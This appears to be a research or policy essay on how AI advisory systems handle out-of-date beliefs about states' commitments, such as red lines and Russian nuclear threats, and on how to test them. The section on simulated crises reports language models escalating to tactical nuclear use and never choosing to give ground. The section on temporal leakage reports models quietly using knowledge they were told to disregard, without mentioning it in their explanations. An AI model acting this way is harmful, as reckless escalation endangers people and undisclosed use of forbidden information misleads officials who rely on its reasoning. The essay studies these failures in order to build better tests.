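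A crisis system could combine these designs depending on the stakes. Most old beliefs need only a specific label. If a validity condition has failed and a plan involving force depends on the belief, the system could hold approval of the plan until staff re-check the belief or prepare an alternative. A senior official could release the hold by giving a written reason. Central Command could have applied such a rule to the first day's targets without slowing its response to any Iranian attack. The rule would be harder to apply to a rival's intentions after fighting begins, when leaders may be dead, communications may be cut and many validity conditions may have failed at once. Staff should therefore decide in peacetime which few beliefs justify a hold.

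## When does doubting an old belief do more harm than keeping it?

Delaying a plan until staff re-check an old belief prevents one kind of mistake but can cause another. An adviser may assume a red line has lapsed when the rival would still fight over it, and help start a war. Or the adviser may assume it still holds when the rival no longer cares, and needlessly abandon an ally or a useful operation. These mistakes rarely do equal harm, so an official can't decide what to do from the revision risk alone.

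### One red line, two decisions

Norland, the invented country with a red line over foreign troops at the port of Sund, illustrates the difference. Suppose analysts put the revision risk at 20 per cent, leaving an 80 per cent chance that Norland would still attack if foreign troops arrived. A government is deciding whether to send a battalion there. In one case, the troops would go for an exercise that could be held elsewhere. In the other, a third country is about to invade, and the port will fall unless the battalion is sent. All the figures are invented.

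| | Exercise | Defence of the port |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of crossing a live red line | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of respecting a lapsed one | 5 | 600 |
| Expected cost of sending troops | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 |
| Expected cost of holding back | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.2 × 600 = 120 |
| Cheaper choice | Hold back | Send troops |

Sending troops becomes the cheaper choice when the revision risk is higher than

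A / (A + B)

where A is the cost of crossing a live red line and B is the cost of respecting a lapsed one. The threshold is 95 per cent for the exercise and 14 per cent for the defence of the port, so a 20 per cent risk justifies opposite advice.

Officials would probably argue more about the 600 than about the 20 per cent. They could also look for a middle option, such as asking Norland privately. A system can help by stating how high the revision risk would have to be to change its advice. Officials can then dispute the costs without redoing the intelligence assessment.

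Wrongly doubting a rival's promise of restraint often does less harm than wrongly trusting it. Extra missile defences at Diego Garcia would have cost Britain and the United States relatively little if Iran's limit on missile range had still been in force, and would have been very useful once the limit no longer applied.

### Israel's alert in the spring of 1973

False alarms may also do harm later by making people slower to respond to the next warning. The usual example is Israel's alert of 1973. In April, Mossad sources, including Ashraf Marwan, warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the warning more seriously, and the government agreed to prepare. During the alert, code-named Blue-White, the army formed new units ahead of schedule and moved equipment closer to the fronts. Accounts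 differ on how many reservists it called up. Estimates of the cost range from about 10 million dollars to several times that. No attack came, and the army ended the alert in August.

The usual account is that Ze'ira gained authority by being right, and that Elazar, having been wrong himself, deferred to him in October. Some evidence supports this. Elazar prepared for war in the spring against Ze'ira's advice, but largely accepted the same advice in the first days of October. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, also shifted, from telling the general staff in May to be ready for war in the second half of the summer to publicly predicting, by the end of July, ten years without a major war.

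The alert may still have mattered less than the story suggests. Ze'ira had already been right in December 1972, so his reputation didn't depend on the spring alert. The approaching election and the leaders' confidence in the regular army, which Oren emphasises, would have discouraged a call-up in October even without the false alarm. Elazar also pressed for a large call-up as soon as he had a definite warning, which suggests he hadn't lost faith in warnings. And some of the money was well spent, because the units and equipment were available when the war came.

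The alarm may not have been false. Sadat later described the events of that spring as part of his deception, but some historians think he intended to attack in May and postponed it, partly because Syria wasn't ready. If they are right, Elazar's doubts were justified and his colleagues drew the wrong lesson from the quiet summer.

Better evidence that false alarms make people respond less to later warnings comes from research on tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. A family deciding whether to shelter is very different from a general staff with its own intelligence service, but the result is a good reason to give some weight to lost attention when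 deciding how readily a system should raise doubts.

### Russian warnings over Ukraine

*Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg, 2026) reports that Russia has issued well over a hundred nuclear threats since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That September, according to The Cipher Brief, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use "all the means at our disposal" to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff". President Joe Biden took him seriously, saying in October that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023, *Deter and Divide*). Four years later, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, although Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia and attacked nuclear-capable bombers there.

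Many people have concluded that Russia's nuclear warnings were a bluff. Real Clear Defense (2026) reports that American officials saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture after the threats, yet Western leaders still held back weapons for fear of escalation. Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn argue in the Polish magazine Nowa Europa Wschodnia (November 2026) that Ukraine has kept crossing Russia's red lines while Western fears have limited military aid to Ukraine. They think using nuclear weapons could do Moscow more harm than good. A Ukrainian version of the article, on the news site ZAXID.NET, notes that nuclear powers have lost wars to countries without nuclear weapons, as France did in Algeria. If this view is right, Western governments respected a red line that didn't exist, and Ukraine suffered for it. The belief would then have been false from the start rather than out of date.

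In *The limits of nuclear threats* (2026), the physicist and arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig explains Russia's restraint differently. He argues that international opposition forced Moscow to fall back on its published doctrine, which at the time allowed a nuclear response to conventional attack only if the state's existence was in danger. The war posed no such danger, because Russia could avoid defeat by withdrawing. When Russia annexed Ukrainian regions in the autumn of 2022, it seemed to be trying to present their loss as a threat to its existence, but most countries rejected the annexation. Under pressure from many states, including China and India, Russia then affirmed that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

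Podvig concludes that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable", but accepts that nobody outside knows for certain whether Russia considered using them that autumn. If it did, the warnings were not simply bluff. Russia's restraint may have depended on pressure from other governments, so an adviser would need to check whether that pressure would be as strong next time.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the opposite case in a law journal the same month. Life.ru's *Решающий фактор* (2026) reports that he argued Ukraine and its supporters had already done things that could formally meet Russia's conditions for nuclear use, but that no "direct need" for it had arisen. He warned them not to treat the absence of a strike as proof that Moscow had ruled one out. In Kommersant's *Медведев назвал условие использования ядерного оружия Россией*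 (2026), he says that Russia never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war, but might strike first if Western countries gave Ukraine such weapons, openly or in secret.

Sanders (2026) reports the same article for Newsweek under the headline *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*. A system that stored only that headline could lead an official to conclude wrongly that the red line had lapsed, since NATO had crossed it and nothing had happened, or that an attack was imminent. Medvedev was describing conditions that permit a strike. Once they are met, the president weighs whether a strike would be proportionate to the damage.

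Medvedev's argument is convenient for Moscow because it fits any outcome. He also writes that the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons once the doctrine's conditions arise. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that those conditions may already have arisen without a strike. Sanders adds that Medvedev is known for fiery rhetoric and has limited direct power. But his point about restraint is sound whatever his motives, and independent analysts make it too.

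Stulberg writes that recent Russian setbacks and Ukraine's bolder strikes are now testing the belief that the threats are hollow. A series of small attacks on Russia's nuclear forces could add up until a preventive nuclear strike seemed worth the risk. CNA's *US NATO Russian Strategic Stability in Ukraine* (2023) had warned that the effects of Western steps might build up slowly, making red lines harder to gauge. Some predictions of escalation have also never been properly tested. Days after the invasion, Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, said that nuclear escalation would become a possibility if Russia's campaign began to look like a military disaster. The article on ZAXID.NET quotes this as an example of excessive fear, but it also says that neither Kyiv nor the West tried to inflict such a disaster. If so, Russia's restraint is weak evidence against his prediction.

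### What ten uneventful crossings can show

A hypothetical example shows how much an analyst can learn from red lines crossed without retaliation. Suppose the analyst sees a 50 per cent chance that Russia would never use nuclear weapons over Ukraine and a 50 per cent chance that it would at some unknown threshold. Suppose also that, if there is a threshold, each new step by Ukraine or its allies has a 5 per cent chance of crossing it.

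Ten steps then pass without a nuclear response. If the threshold exists, that would happen about 60 per cent of the time, so by Bayes's rule the probability that Russia would never respond rises only from 50 to 63 per cent. Another step of the same kind carries a 1.9 per cent risk, compared with 2.5 per cent for the first. But if the eleventh step is more serious, with a 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold if it exists, the risk is 7.5 per cent, three times that of the first step.

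The record is also biased, because governments chose which lines to cross and probably began with those that seemed safest. It also omits warnings that worked, since those lines were never crossed. An advisory system should therefore record exactly what each side did and how Russia responded. If an entry reads only "red line crossed, no retaliation", an official might treat the delivery of tanks as evidence of how Russia would respond to strikes on nuclear bombers.

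### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave in crises, but not how they handle old evidence. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) used five models to run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose among 27 actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear use was rare, and was most common with a version of GPT-4 that had no safety training. The five models are now several generations old.

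Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of two fictional nuclear powers in a scenario loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, described only in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

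| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's own summary of the study, adds that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons.

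The games most relevant to old beliefs are those in which GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint. In one, it held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, just before the deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude was close to victory one turn before the deadline and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

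Payne also counts a third game as a disastrous misreading, but in that game Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. The prediction seems to have failed mainly because of the accident.

Neither Payne nor Rivera's team tested beliefs of different ages. Payne's software made older moves fade from a model's memory, except for serious betrayals, but it applied the same rule throughout, so the results can't show what difference age made. The latest evidence for Gemini's belief about GPT-5.2 came from the previous turn, so the belief wasn't old, but the approaching deadline had changed the consequences of restraint. Recording that the belief held only while no deadline was near would have given a more useful warning than recording its age.

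There were too few games to generalize the results beyond these three models and scenarios. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. The models also played leaders who wanted to win, whereas an advisory system gives its assessment to someone else.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second. All six chose more severe actions in the second round, but explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about what an adversary might be planning. An official who read only these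 explanations might not notice that the advice had become more aggressive, or that the model had barely considered whether the rival's intentions had changed.

### When others can see the doubt

A government that openly doubts a rival's red line gives the rival a reason to prove the line is real. Sergey Karaganov, a Russian commentator mentioned by Podvig, has argued for using nuclear weapons against a NATO country to restore the fear that once existed. That is one man's proposal, and he accepted that Russia would first have to explain itself to friendly countries. The Russian government responded less drastically, by revising its doctrine in November 2024. Podvig takes the new wording as a sign that Moscow knew its earlier threats had a weak basis. A leaked assessment that a red line had lapsed could prompt a similar effort to strengthen it.

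Openly doubting a rival's restraint can be dangerous too. In November 1983, while NATO was practising the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert in response. A later review for the American president called that decision fortunate, although historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. An advisory system that treated every precaution as a sign of hostile intent, and recommended matching it, could have made the situation worse.

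SCEEUS's *Decoding Russian Nuclear Rhetoric* warns that others may interpret a Western reaction as appropriate, as escalation or as acquiescence, whatever the government meant by it. When a system reports that an old belief is doubtful, a government would therefore be sensible to start with steps the rival is unlikely to see or misread, such as collecting more intelligence or asking a question through a private channel. Troop movements and public statements are riskier, though they may be necessary if the rival has changed its plans.

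A rival can also create doubt on purpose. *Fifty shades of red* (Sinovets, 2023) argues that Russia's ambiguous language about red lines has spread fear and speculation about nuclear war. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) argues that imprecise discussion of such threats helps those who want to frighten others. According to Chatham House, most of the alarmed Western commentary has followed Russian rhetoric more than Russian doctrine.

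Software could make this tactic more effective. Suppose a system starts with a 1 per cent chance that Moscow has decided to use nuclear weapons, and raises the odds by 5 per cent after each vague threat. If it treats a hundred threats as independent evidence, the estimate reaches 57 per cent. In a project called RuBase, Stulberg and Stephan De Spiegeleire already use AI to evaluate Russian statements about deterrence and nuclear threats, according to Georgia Tech's *Applying AI to Decipher Putin's Red Lines*. Any such tool needs to allow for the possibility that officials make threats because they expect analysts to count them.

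A threat should raise the estimated risk of a nuclear strike only if officials would be more likely to make it after a real decision to strike than as part of ordinary intimidation. Medvedev has raised the prospect of nuclear strikes repeatedly since 2022, so another article from him should change the estimate very little. Ignoring him altogether would be a mistake, because Moscow could then hide a real warning among the routine ones. Signs that Russia was moving warheads out of storage would be much stronger evidence. But a lack of such signs means only that analysts have not detected preparations, and leaders can consider a strike without preparing for one.

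## How could an advisory system be tested for stale beliefs before use?

The obvious test is backtesting, in which testers limit a system to information available shortly before a known reversal and check whether it warns that the old belief may not last. For example, they could supply only documents from before November 2024 and ask whether a conventional attack on Belarus could lead to a Russian nuclear response. A good answer would describe the 2020 policy, which did not cover such an attack, and add that Russia had been replacing such policy documents every few years.

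However, a model whose training data ended in 2025 would probably have learned about the new decree. It might warn about the old policy only because it had been trained on what came next, and testers would wrongly conclude that it could anticipate policy changes. It could then miss the next reversal, which would not be in its training data.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Llama model. The test had 675 questions about facts (such as who was the American president in 2022), 303 about words that had since changed their meaning, and 689 about events that a later shock had altered. For example, a model told that it was 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the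 pandemic that delayed them had not yet happened.

The instruction worked about 82.5 per cent of the time for facts and 70 per cent for words, but only 19.2 per cent for the altered events. Backtesting a commitment is most like the altered-events task, because the model is asked about a promise and has to disregard the death, war or election that ended it. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better on the altered events, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

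Success in that study meant only that the model switched to the older answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether knowledge that models had been told to ignore still improved their forecasts. They gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use no information from after 1 January 2023. All nine could have learned the outcomes of 201 questions in training, while the other 276 outcomes were too recent for any of them to have learned. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the two sets, and 33 per cent for questions on politics and geopolitics. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, so the remaining gap probably came from what the models remembered.

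Asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash put the probability at 100 per cent and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should not have known about. Most leaks were harder to see. Almost 99 per cent of the reasoning models' written explanations did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. Their better results in the study by Gao and colleagues may therefore show mainly that they are good at working out which answer the instruction calls for.

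Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, measured leakage, which occurs when a model uses later information despite an explicit instruction not to. They found that it varies greatly with the task and the model. They used 1,757 stock-price predictions, 304 questions about the dates of unexpected events, 630 requests for facts about Wikipedia topics and 98 requests for notable research papers. For prices and events, they counted only cases in which the model could recall the outcome when asked directly. The table shows how often leakage occurred.

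| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 7% | 44% | 6% |
| Events one week after the pretended date | 38% | 27% | 98% |
| Events one year after the pretended date | 4% | 2% | 72% |
| Wikipedia facts | 10% | 21% | 14% |
| Research papers | 86% | 81% | 77% |

On the event questions, leakage was worst when the event came just after the pretended date. A backtest set shortly before a reversal would have the same problem. The event questions may exaggerate the problem, because their wording revealed that the event had happened and the only correct response was to decline to answer. Asking the models to check their own answers often reduced leakage, but it made little difference on the Wikipedia facts.

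### Cutoffs and searches that let the future in

Testers don't need the model to forget anything if they use only events from after its training cutoff, but the stated cutoff may be earlier than the real one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. The model first said it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated their meeting to 15 November. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a visit. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

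The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a tester reused the question in 2025. A model given the test date could infer that the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could be settled earlier only if she had died. Similarly, if testers choose commitments because their collapse made news, a system can score well by answering that every commitment in the test collapsed.

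If an advisory system searches for documents, later information can also leak into the test through the search results. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, restricted Google searches to pages dated before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41 per cent, at least one page gave the answer outright. One page, supposedly last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline running to 2025 that mentioned no war. With the leaking pages, a model's average Brier score improved from 0.24 to about 0.11.

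Stricter filters help, but they still let some later facts through. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found such facts in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. At that rate, a system that read 50 independent results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one later fact, though that fact might not concern the question.

### Designs that keep the outcome out

Some researchers train models only on text published up to a certain date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, released a model for each year from 2013 to 2024, so the training text for the December 2023 model contains nothing about Russia's decree of November 2024. Testers can check such a model with the perplexity method, as *DatedGPT* (2026) did, because text from after the cutoff should become steadily harder for it to predict. The largest of the yearly models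 has only 4 billion parameters and averaged 58 per cent on seven standard reasoning tests, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary Google model of similar size. Testers could use these models to find out whether text from before a reversal contained signs of it, or whether the belief records and risk formulas around a model would have produced a timely warning. The results wouldn't show how the much larger model that a ministry buys would behave.

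The actual system can be tested on changes that happened after its training cutoff. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested models on recent deaths and departures from office. They asked direct questions, such as whether Anne Hidalgo was still mayor of Paris, and indirect ones, such as which leaders of European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. They kept an indirect question only if the model named the outdated person every time when it could not search. With search on and effort set to high, almost all the models found a death when asked about it directly. Accuracy on the indirect questions about deaths was typically 27.5 percentage points lower, mostly because the models never searched to check whether the person was still alive.

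Officials will often ask indirect questions, such as which of three bases to use, without mentioning the promise that makes one of them seem safe. A test should therefore include both direct questions about commitments and indirect ones like this. The main limitation is that few commitments change between a new model's cutoff and the day a government wants to use it, so there will be few cases to test.

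Testers can use invented states instead of waiting for real events. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of documents, one with real names and one with invented names, so that any difference in a model's scores would show how much it relied on memory. Testers could similarly write an archive about an imaginary government and change its policy partway through. The government shouldn't resemble a real one too closely, since a model might recognise details such as a cleric's 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range even if the names were changed. This test can show whether a system notices evidence and applies conditions correctly, but not whether its expectations about real governments are realistic.

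*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind about everyday life. In one, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked models whether the old belief still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and asked for a plan that depended on it. The best model got 55.2 per cent right overall. Published crisis simulations also use invented states, but they did not vary the age of beliefs.

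Live forecasts are the most realistic test. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) collected search results every two days for 150 open questions from prediction markets, then replayed the stored results to the models after the outcomes were known. This prevents the outcomes from leaking through search, but a model released later may know them from training, so the paper ranked only models released before the questions opened. All the questions closed within two weeks, but a state's promise may last for decades.

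### A test for commitments

A practical test could combine invented states, which allow controlled comparisons, with a live list of real promises. The following design is a proposal.

Each invented case begins with a pledge, such as a promise not to station troops on a disputed island, and a dozen dated documents. In one version, a fishing treaty lapses and the defence ministry orders barracks for the island. In the other, the government renews the treaty and orders the same barracks for a mainland port. A new president takes office in both, so a system can't succeed just by reacting to a change of leader. Each version is written twice, once with the pledge stating the conditions under which it holds and once without.

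| What happens | Pledge lasts "while the fishing treaty is in force" | Pledge states no condition |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty lapses, barracks for the island | Warn that the pledge no longer applies | Warn that the pledge has probably lapsed |
| Treaty renewed, barracks for the mainland | Rely on the pledge and name the condition | Rely on the pledge |

Testers would ask each version the three kinds of question from *STALE*. Comparing the two columns would show how much a stated condition helps. Ahmed and colleagues tested this only for end dates.

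The first two scores are

missed changes = overtaken pledges without a warning / all overtaken pledges

false warnings = live pledges with a warning / all live pledges

Testers should decide beforehand what level of revision risk counts as a warning. A system that always warns catches every overtaken pledge but also gives a false warning on every live one, so it helps to count a pair as right only if the system warns about the overtaken pledge and not about its twin. Under this rule, systems that always warn or never warn score zero, and one that warns at random gets at most a quarter of the pairs right on average.

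Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar check for software that stores facts about a user in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. They score excessive and insufficient revision separately, and their 50 cases include conclusions that seem to depend on a changed fact but still have other support. A commitments test should include such cases too, for example a pledge that a second treaty also guarantees.

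Testing calibration requires a third group of cases, in which nothing suggests a change and only the time since the last confirmation varies. The documents would include a list of 60 earlier pledges in the invented world, with each one's start and end dates. If the author generated the list by giving each pledge a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, the revision risk should be about 1 per cent after three months, 7 per cent after 18 months and 26 per cent after six years. Testers can compare the system's figures with these without waiting for outcomes. The system can estimate the rate only roughly from 60 pledges, so any answer from about 20 to 31 per cent would be reasonable for the six-year case.

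An advisory system needs more than good calibration to be useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone pick the winner. A system that gave every real commitment a 5 per cent risk of being out of date could be just as well calibrated, but it wouldn't help an official decide which ones to re-check.

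### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose a good system gets 60 per cent of the pairs right. The table shows roughly how many pairs testers would need to distinguish it from three other systems, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with at most a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference.

| Compared with | That system's share of pairs right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| A system that always warns | 0% | 5 |
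| A system that warns at random | At most 25% | 20 |
| A slightly worse system | 50% | 230 to 390 |

The lower figure in the last row applies if both systems answer the same pairs and, on 30 per cent of those pairs, one system is right and the other is wrong. The higher figure applies if one system's successes are unrelated to the other's. Small differences between systems are also hard to establish in practice. With 144 scored questions, Tao and colleagues could not separate their three best models.

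About 100 pairs would be a sensible minimum before use, because that many would let testers estimate the rates of missed changes and false warnings to within about 10 percentage points. The pairs need different plots, since a hundred versions of the island story would mostly test the same skill. The real promises also need to come from different leaders, because if one leader made most of them, a single lucky guess about that leader's successor could decide the result.

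The live list would give less precise results. If testers followed 200 real commitments, each with a 5 per cent chance of lapsing in a year, about ten would lapse in the first year. Testers would quickly spot a system that always warned of a lapse, because about 190 commitments would hold. But if a system caught seven of the ten lapses, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. Governments should therefore keep scoring the system against the list after they start using it.

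### What public benchmarks cover

No public benchmark appears to compare models' beliefs about states' older commitments with their beliefs about recent ones. The 5,525 questions in *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) test whether a system can answer from 415 geopolitical and intelligence reports. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) measures which policies models prefer in crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) compares their tendencies on escalation and arms control by country. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) is closer because it questions models at dated points in an unfolding conflict, but it does not compare old promises with recent ones. The models it tested reasoned fairly consistently about whether NATO would formally enter the war, but less so about what individual governments would do.

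*BlindToChange* would probably be the easiest to extend. Its software already collects leaders' deaths and departures from office automatically, and could supply new changes of leader every few months. Experts would still have to decide which of each former leader's promises still held.
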